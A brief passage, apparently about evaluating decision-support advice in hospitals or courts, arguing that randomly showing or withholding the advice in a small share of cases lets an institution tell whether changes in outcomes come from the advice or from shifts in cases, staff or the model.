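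Whatever rule a hospital or court adopts, it could keep showing or withholding advice at random in a small share of cases. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a group's results changed because of the advice or because the cases, the staff or the model changed.
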